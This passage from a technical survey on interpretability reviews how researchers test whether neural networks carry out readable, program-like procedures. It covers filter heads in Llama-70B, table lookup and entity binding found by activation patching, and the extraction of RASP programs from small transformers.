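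A third task was to identify plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. This task had no symbol labels, so the researchers asked people to judge the network's outputs. The raters rejected 58.8% of the outputs for edge and 60.0% for shape. They rejected 46.7% for texture, but human judgment is a poor standard when the photograph doesn't show the property clearly, and the raters barely agreed with each other on texture (Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

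In other systems, described in *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025), a language model writes a program that calls ready-made vision models as modules. One of these systems, ViperGPT, has a general question-answering model called BLIP-2 as a module. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) reports that BLIP-2 by itself often outperformed ViperGPT or accounted for most of its performance, so it looks much like the bypass module in the text network. Yet ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2, so the other modules could largely compensate for its absence. According to the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), current evaluations of such systems do not prove that any particular intermediate output caused the answer.

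### When the annotation is only one of several good answers

Agreement with annotation is good evidence that a module's output means what its name suggests, especially over hundreds of examples. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a picture shows a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat. `find[dogs]` could return the two black animals, and `filter[black]` could then keep only the dog. The count would be correct, but `find` would score an F1 of only 0.5. A person could still easily read this program, which looks for black things first and dogs second. The annotation is based on one way of dividing the task between modules, so a low score could mean either that the modules divide it in another sensible way or that their output is meaningless.

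*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes a similar case in a network that marks objects in images. Researchers attached the network's final module to each earlier module to display its output. Most modules behaved as intended, but one had become a preprocessing step for the others, so it would have failed an annotation test even though it was useful.

The way people divide work among modules may not be the best one either. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) varied how finely they divided the work while keeping the correct programs. On images of digits with different colors, sizes and lighting, networks with one module for each group of related tasks, such as all the colors, generalized better than networks with one module for each task or one for everything. In 3D scenes with new combinations of shape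 and color, processing the image separately for each group raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar combinations from 98.0% to 94.4%.

One reason to prefer the usual division is that its parts can be reused. A `find[dogs]` that returns all dogs works in any program that mentions dogs, including "All the dogs are black", while one that returns only black animals does not. Testing a module in new programs can therefore show whether it is reusable, which its score on familiar programs doesn't.

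Annotation also can't show whether the network uses a correct output. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models that write down an intermediate result, such as a table query or a record of a program's variables, before answering. The test was to edit the intermediate result and check whether the answer changed accordingly. When predicting the output of short programs, the largest model gave an answer that matched its own record in 74% of cases. The answer matched both before and after the edit in only 16%, probably because the model could work out the output from the program itself. On a table task where models first wrote a query, the same model's figures were 66% and 56%. Most of the gap disappeared when the models passed the intermediate result to an external tool that computed the answer.

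## Causal interventions on language models that answer queries in context

General language models have no built-in query modules such as `argmax` or `find`, and they learned mostly by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Yet they can usually find the fruit in a list or read the right cell of a small table in their prompt. A readable filter inside such a model would therefore be a case of emergent readability. The studies below look for filters and lookups, mostly with activation patching.

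### Moving a filter from one prompt to another

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues give the most complete account of such a filter in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They worked mainly with Llama-70B, an open model with 80 layers. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain attention heads in the middle layers put most of their weight on "Peach".

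The researchers suspected that such a head's query vector at the colon, q, holds the condition, "is a fruit", and that each item's key, k, holds what the item is. They tested this with three runs of the model:

1. Run the fruit prompt and save the head's query vector at the colon.
2. Run a prompt that lists, for example, a violin, a cherry, a van and a lamp, and asks for the vehicle. The head attends to "van".
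3. Run the vehicle prompt again, but replace the head's query vector with the saved one. The head now attends to "cherry".

The two lists share no items, so the patch can't have just copied the answer. But the saved vector might represent "peach" rather than "is a fruit", and a cherry resembles a peach more than a van does. To rule this out, the researchers saved query vectors from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none. Patching these vectors into all the relevant heads still made the model choose the fruit from the other list 80% of the time.

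They also tested the keys. In the example, they would insert the fruit query and swap the keys of "cherry" and "lamp". The model then preferred the item that had received the fruit's key in 78.3% of cases. Together, the experiments show that these heads compare a condition with each item's properties, much as a filter does in an ordinary program.

### Finding the heads and scoring them

Because other heads often counteract a patch to a single head, the researchers searched for a set of heads to patch together. They gave each head a mask value m, which is 1 if the head receives the saved query vector and 0 if it keeps its own:

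q = m · q_saved + (1 − m) · q_own

They then trained the mask on 1,024 examples to minimize

−logit(target) + average logit(other items) + λ Σ m

The target is the item in the new list that meets the old condition, such as the cherry. A logit is the model's score for a token before the softmax. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each selected head. The best penalty was 0.02, which left 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. The search did not use information about where the heads attend, but the heads it selected concentrated their attention on matching items.

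The causality score is the share of test cases in which patching the selected heads makes the target the model's most probable choice from the new list. The researchers used 512 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly without patching. They averaged the saved vectors over versions of the prompt with the answer in different positions. Without averaging, the patch sometimes carried over the old answer's position, so the model chose the item at the same position in the new list. Averaging raised the scores by 7 to 10 percentage points.

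The researchers found the 79 heads using object types only, then tested the same heads on other conditions:

| Condition | Causality score |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 |

Random heads scored 0, so even the score for nationality is substantial. That score rose to 0.625 when the prompt began with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities, and the score for landmarks rose to 0.670 with a similar instruction. These increases make sense if the filter can only test a property that the model has already included in an item's key. The model also answered the test questions about rhyme correctly, so it must find rhyming words in another way.

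The filter is largely independent of language. In Gemma-27B, another open model, moving query vectors between any two of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai gave scores of 0.76 to 0.85. Versions of both models with 8 or 9 billion parameters also have filter heads, but these heads transfer less well between tasks.

Adding the query vectors for two conditions gives a filter for "fruit or vehicle", with a score of 0.65. The arithmetic of attention suggests why:

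(q₁ + q₂)·k = q₁·k + q₂·k

If an item scores 6 on a query it matches and 0 on one it doesn't, then a fruit and a vehicle each score 6 on the sum of the fruit and vehicle queries, and a lamp scores 0. The sum differs from a logical "or" because an item that met both conditions would score 12 rather than 6. The test lists contained only one matching item each, so they couldn't reveal the difference.

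### Selecting, counting and checking existence

To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers disabled them by restricting the final token's attention in each head to the marker at the beginning of the text. They searched for heads separately for each task and tested only questions that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy without random heads |
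|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select it by its letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether a match exists | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The selection tasks depend heavily on these heads, while counting and checking existence hardly do. A database would use the same filter for "find the fruit", "count the fruits" and "is there a fruit?" and change only the last step. Llama-70B seems to share its filter among the selection tasks, but not with every task a programmer would solve by filtering.

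Patching the 21 heads rarely transferred the condition even between two existence questions. The search therefore probably missed the mechanism the model uses for these questions, which makes the existence result less informative than it looks. The counting heads had some effect on selection tasks, which suggests that counting shares part of its mechanism with selection and also uses something the researchers haven't identified.

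Patching also did not settle what the heads pass on after finding a match. When the researchers transferred the heads' outputs instead of their query vectors, the probability rose both for the item selected in the old prompt and for the item at the same position in the new prompt. The heads may pass on both the item and its position in the list. But heads in earlier layers could also have passed the condition to later heads, which then selected the item.

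### Marking items in advance

All these results come from prompts with the question after the list. When the question came first, moving the query vectors between prompts had almost no effect, although the model was 99.3% accurate in both orders.

The order of the list and the question matters because each token in these models can use only the text before it. If the list comes first, the model processes "Peach" before it reaches the question about fruit, so it must filter the list at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item against it as it processes the list, and store a mark in the internal states of an item that matches. At the end, it only has to find the mark. Programmers call these two strategies lazy and eager evaluation, respectively.

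To check for the marks, the researchers first tried to erase them by replacing each item's states with those the same word had in a neutral text without a question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last, so the replacement itself did little damage.

They then tried to plant a mark on an item that nobody had asked for. Suppose the list contains a peach, a van, a piano and an owl, and the prompt begins by asking for the vehicle. The experiment combines three changes:

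1. At one layer, replace the states of the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asks for the fruit in the same list.
2. In every layer, replace the states of "piano" with those from a prompt that asks for the musical instrument. The piano now carries a mark.
3. Replace the states of every other item with those from prompts whose question the item doesn't answer, so none of them carries a mark.

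The original question calls for the van, and the question patched in at the end calls for the peach. Yet when the researchers made the first change in an early or middle layer, the piano became the model's most likely answer. This is strong evidence for marks, because no other explanation makes the piano a likely answer. In late layers, where the model has already computed its answer, the first change copied the answer "peach".

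When the question came last, planting a mark had almost no effect. This was inevitable because the states of "piano" can't depend on a question that comes later, so swapping them between prompts with the same list changes nothing. Replacing them with states from neutral text is therefore more informative.

The two strategies overlap. Query vectors saved from prompts with the question first still worked in prompts with the question last, scoring 0.398. Filter heads therefore seem to stay partly active when the model relies mostly on marks. This may be why erasing the marks didn't lower accuracy further.

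These marks closely resemble the 1s and 0s in Mou and colleagues' symbolic executor, but Llama-70B developed them without explicit instruction. The experiments also show that the same model can use two readable procedures for a single task. Someone who tested only one order of question and list would have found a faithful interpretation and wrongly assumed that it covered the other order.

### Looking up a cell in a table

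In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined 16 language models on 2,000 questions and statements about tables. The models' attention patterns suggest three phases. The early layers spread attention over the whole table, the middle layers concentrate it on a few relevant cells, and the late layers spread it out again while the table's contribution to the output grows. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was asked which nation won the most gold medals, its middle layers concentrated attention on the "China" cell and the "Gold" header.

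To test whether these phases matter, the researchers blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered the scores of five models by 44 to 65 percentage points. In the Llama family, blocking the last quarter lowered scores only slightly. One Llama model adapted for tables lost 58.8 points with the first quarter blocked and 6.5 with the last blocked. But the Qwen models' scores fell about equally whichever quarter was blocked, which fits the three phases less well.

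Blocking attention shows where in the model information from the table is needed, but not what the model does with it. A model could use its early layers to work out which column each cell belongs to or to find the answer directly, and blocking attention would disrupt either process. On 200 simple lookups, the 20 cells with the most attention in the middle layers included the model's answer in 53.0% of cases for Llama and 43.9% for Qwen. This is a weak match, because 20 cells are a large part of many tables. When Llama answered incorrectly, these cells included the correct one almost half the time, so many mistakes must arise after the model has found the right cell, or in spite of it.

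Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, studied a single operation in more detail. Their tables contained random values and their questions named a row and a column, as in "What is the score of Alice?" Qwen3-4B, their main model, got 90% of them right. They measured the effect of each patch as

(LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

LD is the logit of the correct cell minus the logit of the wrong cell that an altered prompt points to. A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the preference for the correct cell, and 0 means it has no effect.

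The model appears to find the column by counting. Its tables had a vertical bar between cells and a line break after each row. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict a cell's column number from the model's internal states. The predicted number rose steadily along each row and fell back to zero at the line break. They then moved the target cell by swapping columns, and patched in the activations that 20 attention heads had produced on the original table. The effect was 0.958 for heads chosen because they encode the column number at the separators, but only 0.025 for heads chosen because they encode it at the cells. The corresponding figures for rows were 0.527 and 0.006.

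The column number also behaves somewhat like a number on a scale. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences between the states of columns a given distance apart. Adding the resulting vector for four columns to the right redirected the model with an effect of 1.079, and adding both the one-column and three-column vectors gave 1.169. Moving left worked less well, with an effect of 0.367 for four columns.

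The model relies more on names to find rows than to find columns. Disabling the 20 attention heads that best match the row name in the question with the one in the table lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Disabling the corresponding heads for column names lowered it by only 6.6 percentage points, less than the 13.8 points for random heads. To find Alice's score, the model seems to convert "score" into "third column" and then look for the third cell in Alice's row, whereas a symbolic program would use names in both `select_row(name = Alice)` and `select_value(score)`.

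Counting would help explain why the language models that Ma and colleagues tested usually chose the right row of a 64-column table but the wrong column. The probe's column numbers became less accurate as tables grew, and a count that restarts on every line would cause mistakes within a row. However, this limit doesn't apply to language models in general. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that a model could locate and copy one column among up to 60 others almost perfectly, although in their task it could also recognize the column by comparing its values with the labels in the examples.

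Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to combine into a single procedure because their illustration puts the question before the table, while their formal description puts it after. When they changed only the question, states at the target cell in the middle layers had a large effect on the answer, which is possible only if the question came first. This effect resembles the marking in advance that Sharma and colleagues found. But Zhang and colleagues also describe heads that attend from the question to the table's headers, which requires the opposite order. Different experiments may have used different orders, in which case the stages Zhang and colleagues identified could belong to two procedures.

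### How a model binds an entity to its attributes

A table's layout shows which values belong together. In ordinary sentences, the model has to track these associations itself, a process researchers call binding. Earlier studies of short texts found that models retrieve a fact by its position. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model would find that pie appears in, say, the second statement and then retrieve the person from that statement.

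Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this against two alternatives by designing pairs of texts for which each predicts a different answer:

| Position | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

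They ran the model on the other text, saved its state at the last token just before it retrieved the answer, and inserted that state into the run on the original text. If the state holds a position, the model should retrieve the answer from the second statement, "jam". If it holds the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer would stay "tea".

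With 20 statements, all three mechanisms had an effect. Position dominated near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small model. Many of the other answers came from statements close to the predicted position, which suggests that position identified only the approximate location. In those cases, names and pointers helped the model select the exact statement.

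The architecture explains why the model uses pointers. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the state of "Tim" can't record what Tim loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim", and then follow it. The researchers confirmed that this pointer isn't the answer itself by transferring one to a word absent from the original text, such as "cod". The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they patched the next layer, after retrieval.

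They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each statement i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_name · [i = L] + w_pointer · [i = R]

P, L and R are the statements indicated by the position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve centered on P that is wider when P is in the middle of the text, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. After fitting the weights, the researchers compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities in held-out patched runs. The average similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every statement the same probability, because it put most of the probability on one statement, which was often the wrong one.

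The formula is easy to read, but the model adds up three kinds of evidence where a programmer would write a single lookup, and a longer list changes how much each kind contributes. A simple symbolic interpretation can therefore work well on the two or three statements of a typical demonstration and fail on 20. The researchers found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models. Adding filler sentences between the statements weakened the influence of names and made positions even less precise.

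A model sometimes has to keep several facts about each entity apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts saying, for example, where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. They numbered the entities and relations in order of appearance. If Jose is the second person, current residence is the second relation, and Jose lives in Berlin, then "Berlin" belongs in cell (2, 2). A regression using two to five directions in the model's middle layers recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Plotted along the two main directions, the facts formed a grid, so the model had in effect arranged them as a table.

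The researchers then moved the internal state of "Berlin" across this grid. The model was most likely to answer "Berlin" when that state was in the cell matching the question, and less likely as the state moved away from it. Disturbing the states along the grid lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. Shifting the relation number in the question by one made the original answer less likely and the answer from the neighboring cell more likely.

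This is good evidence that the model uses the grid for these questions, but the questions were unusual. They gave the pair "Sean to Perm" as an example and asked for the corresponding answer for Jose, instead of asking directly where Jose lives. The researchers chose this form because the model could answer a direct question by matching words in the text. It is therefore unclear whether the grid matters as much for direct questions.

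An analysis of attention patterns alone would probably have missed much of this machinery. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that processes images and text, and compares heads identified by interventions with an earlier list of heads ranked by where they attend. The top 100 heads on that list included 23 of the 32 that read the relevant part of the image, but only 3 of the 18 involved in binding, about as many as expected by chance.

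### Writing a query instead of executing one

Models that translate questions into SQL are another natural place to look for symbolic programs. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, trained three small language models for this purpose. For example, the model receives a request for employees' salaries from highest to lowest and a description of the table's columns, and it has to write:

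`SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC`

The model's input contains no rows, so it can't find the highest salary or return an answer. Instead, it writes a program for a database to run. That program is readable by design, so an explanation of the model has to cover how it translates the question. Sorting instructions in the program don't show that the model could sort the rows itself. Llama-70B, by contrast, has filter heads that pick out items without the model writing a filter.

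Harrasse and colleagues first replaced names in the question or the table description to see which ones the model used. In the simplest version of the task, the model took the table's name from the description and the column names from the question. It could copy the column names from the question because the description used the same ones. The researchers therefore replaced some of them in the question with synonyms, such as "earnings" for "salary", to make the model connect each synonym to its column.

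The researchers also decoded the model's intermediate states into words to reconstruct the order in which a query takes shape. In a model with 500 million parameters, SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers than table names, so the model seems to determine the kind of query before the details. This evidence is observational because the researchers did not test the order by intervening on those states.

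Their attempts to isolate the parts responsible had mixed success. In a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, they estimated the importance of each internal connection and kept only the attention heads at the ends of the most important ones. With 14 of the 32 heads, the model recovered 85.4% accuracy on simple queries. In the two larger models, this method recovered only 5–10%, partly because the most important connections often involved the feedforward networks rather than the heads. Keeping every layer with an important head raised the 500-million-parameter model's accuracy to 71.6%, but this no longer isolated particular heads.

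As a check, the researchers selected heads with a second method and compared the two sets. In the first layer, the sets overlapped more than a random selection would in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth the overlap was 70%, against 75% for random heads. Activation patching also gave markedly different results for different prompts of the same kind. The researchers therefore could not reduce the computation to one stable set of parts, even where the output was always a short SQL query.

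## Extracting whole programs from ordinary transformers

Patching experiments on large language models have found parts of procedures, such as the attention heads that filter a list, but not a complete program that runs from input to answer. Researchers can now often recover such a program from a small transformer trained on a single task. They write it in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

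### A language shaped like a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP. A program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and computes new sequences of the same length with three kinds of operation:

| Operation | Effect | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | Compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition | A head's attention pattern |
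| aggregate | Averages, for each position, the values at the positions marked for it | The weighted sum that the head outputs |
| Element-wise | Computes a new value at each position from the values already there | The feedforward network |

Suppose the input is the five durations from the Olympic table: 30, 20, 25, 35, 40. This program finds the longest:

```
longer  = select(tokens, tokens, >)
is_max  = (selector_width(longer) == 0)
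longest = aggregate(select(is_max, True, ==), tokens)
```

For each duration, the first line marks all the longer ones. selector_width counts these marks, which gives 2, 4, 3, 1, 0. Only the fifth duration has none longer, so is_max is true there and false elsewhere. In the third line, every position selects the fifth and copies its value, so the result is 40 everywhere. Weiss and colleagues describe select as filtering and aggregate as reducing the filtered values, which also fairly describes many database queries. RASP has no loops that run longer for some inputs than for others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

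A RASP program shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but not that training produces that solution. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. They then trained a transformer to produce both the right answers and the program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Because training rewarded those attention patterns, they are weak evidence for a program, as with Neural Enquirer's column labels. Transformers trained on answers alone only "occasionally" found the RASP solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that similarity to the RASP solution varied between tasks, with only a partial match for reversing a string.

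### Short programs and longer inputs

Length generalization means staying accurate on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers generalize this way on tasks that have a short RASP program. This is plausible because the same short program works on inputs of any length. A network that has learned it should stay accurate on longer inputs, unlike one that has learned patterns found only in short ones.

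The paper uses a restricted dialect, RASP-L, which leaves out operations that transformers find hard to learn. RASP-L programs can count, find the most frequent symbol, and copy a string in which no token repeats. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers easily learn to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have RASP-L programs. They struggle to do so on addition, copying arbitrary strings, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even), which have no known RASP-L program. In that paper, a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and uses more repetitions for harder problems, generalized better on such tasks than the alternatives.

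Copying shows how much a small change in the task can matter. If no token repeats, the model can find the token it has just written in the original string and write the one that follows. In "a b a c", this rule fails after the model writes the first "a", because "a" is followed by "b" in one place and "c" in another.

All this evidence concerns behaviour, and a model might generalize on a task that has a short program without running that program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore developed a method for extracting the program from the trained weights in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026).

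### From weights to a program

Their dialect, D-RASP, replaces RASP's yes-or-no marks with softmax attention. Its select operation gives a pair of positions i and j the score

qᵢᵀ A kⱼ

where q and k are variables the program has already computed and A is a matrix. In the simplest case, q and k are one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for every other token. The score is then a single entry of A, in the row for one token and the column for the other. A person can read A as a table showing which tokens attend to which.

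The first step is to rewrite the transformer as a D-RASP program with the same outputs. The obstacle is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so one can't separate the token's contribution from the position's. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing the divisor with a constant has a negligible effect on the model's outputs.

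Under this assumption, the vector at each position in the first layer is effectively a sum Et + Pp. Here t and p are one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and E and P are the embedding matrices. If M combines the head's query and key matrices, the attention score is

(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ M (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)pⱼ

Each of the four terms is a select operation, and the rows and columns of each bracketed matrix stand for tokens or positions. The model's internal dimensions, which usually mean nothing by themselves, are absorbed into these matrices and no longer appear separately.

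The extracted program is exact but can be very long. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each variable continues unchanged and also passes through each of the four heads, which makes five versions, and the feedforward network adds an output for each version. Over four layers, the two initial variables become 20, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Every head compares all pairs of variables from the layers below, so the fourth layer needs 4 × 2,000² = 16 million select operations. The full translation of this four-layer model has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

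The second step prunes this program. Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network a gate that either keeps the signal or replaces it with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. They train the gates to minimize

KL(original ‖ pruned) + λ × (number of connections kept)

The KL divergence compares the two models' output probabilities, and λ controls how strongly training favors pruning. The procedure first removes connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally individual select operations, so it never has to write out the 16 million lines. The layer normalization constants come from the same training.

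The last step replaces the remaining matrices and feedforward networks with simple operations from a library where possible. The library includes "same token", "previous position" and an operation that puts a 1 at the largest entry and a 0 everywhere else. If nothing fits a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result. In the published programs, the library replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections onto output tokens and 19% of the feedforward operations, so people still have to interpret much of what the method extracts automatically.

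Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so one different number in a sorted list of 100 makes that input a mismatch. They compare the program's output with the model's rather than with the correct answer, so a program for a flawed model has to reproduce its mistakes. They appear to apply the threshold before the last step, because after it the published program for counting matches on only 86% of inputs and the one for an interleaved majority task on only 80%. The average over all programs is 95%.

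Each line of the program started as an exact description of part of the network, and the researchers checked how every simplification affected the model's outputs. This is stronger evidence that the model runs the program than matching answers, which would not be enough alone.

### The most frequent symbol

For the first example, the model reads a string such as "o b r o", followed by a separator, and has to output the most frequent letter. The one-layer model and the four-layer model both reduce to the same three lines, shown here with clearer names:

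```
shares     = aggregate(all positions, token)
scores     = project(shares, same token)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first line has no selector, so all positions up to the current one get equal weight. At the separator there are six positions (the start marker, four letters and the separator), so "o" has a share of 2/6 and every other token has 1/6. The second line multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and gives the two markers a score of zero. "O" scores about 3,333 and "b" and "r" about 1,667 each, so "o" gets nearly all the probability after the softmax. Scoring the markers zero matters when the string has only one letter, because the letter and both markers then have equal shares.

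Neural Programmer had a built-in operator for finding the most frequent entry in a column. Here training produced much the same operation in a network without any operators. When Huang and colleagues trained the one-layer model from ten random starting points, pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten models gave the same program, so a diagram of the connections would overstate how much the models differ.

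### Sorting a list

The second example is a model with one layer and one head. It reads the list 10, 15, 4, 9 and writes 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker, one token at a time. Its program has five lines:

```
larger     = select(query = token, key = token, A)
blend      = aggregate(larger, token)
choice     = element_wise(blend)
scores     = project(choice, same token)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

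The matrix A has its highest entries where the key is slightly larger than the query, and the entries fall as the key gets larger still. The program therefore finds the next number like this:

| Last token | Where the attention goes | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The smallest number | 4 |
| 4 | Mostly 9 | 9 |
| 9 | Mostly 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | Spread out, as nothing is larger | End marker |

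The element-wise operation turns "mostly 10" into a definite 10. It also turns widely spread attention into the end marker.

Each step corresponds to applying greater_than and then argmin to the same column in Mou and colleagues' symbolic executor. The transformer does both in a single attention step, whereas Neural Enquirer needs two executors to find the row with a maximum. The transformer can combine them because A has an entry for every pair of numbers, more than 22,000 in all. The model has learned the order of about 150 symbols one pair at a time, and it would have no entries for a number outside this range. The longer inputs it generalizes to are longer lists of the same numbers.

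No library entry fitted A or the element-wise operation, so the researchers interpreted both from their inputs and outputs. The program matched the model on 95% of inputs after pruning and on 90% after the final simplification.

### When extraction succeeds

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. These are the results for the model that generalized best on each task:

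| Kind of task | Generalized to longer inputs? | Tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures are addition, parity and copying strings with repeated tokens, as the conjecture would predict. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as the strings of correctly nested brackets. In the formal-language tasks, the model must identify which symbols may come next at each position.

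Not all of the nine successes with formal languages are impressive, since three of the programs use no attention. Two of these use only the current symbol, and the third makes the same prediction everywhere.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep is more interesting. Its first line computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Shares alone don't reveal how many brackets are still open, since one extra opening bracket makes a large difference to the shares in a short string and a small one in a long string. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket if

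share(opening) − share(closing) < 4 × share(start marker)

It allows a closing bracket if more brackets have opened than closed, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal.

This program has four lines. The program for a maximum depth of two has nine, although the task is simpler, because that model gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight and later lines compensate for this. The program for depth twelve has fourteen lines, and one of its feedforward operations partly corrects the errors of another. The length of an extracted program therefore depends on the trained model as well as on the task.

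### Architecture, random seeds and training time

Selecting the best model for each task hides a lot of variation. The researchers tried 108 combinations of size, learning rate and other settings. In one comparison, two models trained to copy a string backwards had the same width, learning rate and dropout rate (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). The researchers extracted a program from the model with four layers of one head each, which was right 99.6% of the time on the longest inputs. They got no program from the model with two layers of four heads each, which was never right on those inputs.

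Such a contrast may partly be luck, since models with identical settings also differ. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task with the same settings and different random seeds:

| Task | Generalized | Gave a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| More common bit, 0 or 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
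| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 |

Counting is one of the eight successes in the main results, but nine of these ten models failed at it. The table also shows a strong but imperfect link between generalization and extraction. At least three models generalized without yielding a program, and at least three yielded a program despite falling below the 90% accuracy the researchers required on the longest inputs.

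Extraction can fail until very late in training. After 1,400 steps, a model learning to copy strings without repeated tokens was right on 99.9% of short inputs and 81.0% of the longest ones, but the method could not extract a program from the copy saved at that point. It succeeded with the fully trained model, which was right on 99.1% of the longest inputs.

Training can also replace one program with another. In the task without repeated pairs, a token may occur more than once, so the model has to match the last two tokens to find its place. After 3,300 steps, it did this with two select operations, one for each token, and added their scores. By the end of training, its feedforward network combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and the model matched on that variable instead. Both versions were right on more than 99% of inputs at every length, so the change could not be detected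 from accuracy alone. An interpretation that is correct at one point in training may therefore be wrong after further training.

### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues suggest that models that don't generalize rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms". That may be true, but a failed extraction is weak evidence for it.

Most failures occurred because no set of constants could replace the divisors in layer normalization without changing the model's predictions too much. In those cases, the method stopped before searching for a short program. It would therefore miss any readable procedure that used the division as a step.

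In bracket matching, for example, the method succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at the normalization step for a depth of 3, even though that model made no mistakes at any length. A short program for depth 3 certainly exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-4 program produces one. The network may have learned something other than this program, but the failure doesn't show that it did.

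Four other formal-language models also generalized but didn't yield a program. In one case, the failure is expected in theory because the language can't be expressed in C-RASP, a dialect built around counting that has been linked to length generalization. Yet the model was right on every test input of up to 150 tokens, though Huang and colleagues note that they hadn't designed especially hard test inputs for it.

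The test is also somewhat circular. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where a model that doesn't generalize makes erratic mistakes. Even if such a model runs a neat program on short inputs, that program won't reproduce the mistakes on long ones. The researchers checked this with six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and much worse on the longest. When they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could extract programs from three of the six. For the other three, replacing the divisors still eliminated almost all agreement with the model. So the original test was too strict for half of these models, though a program that matches only on short inputs can't explain the errors on longer ones.

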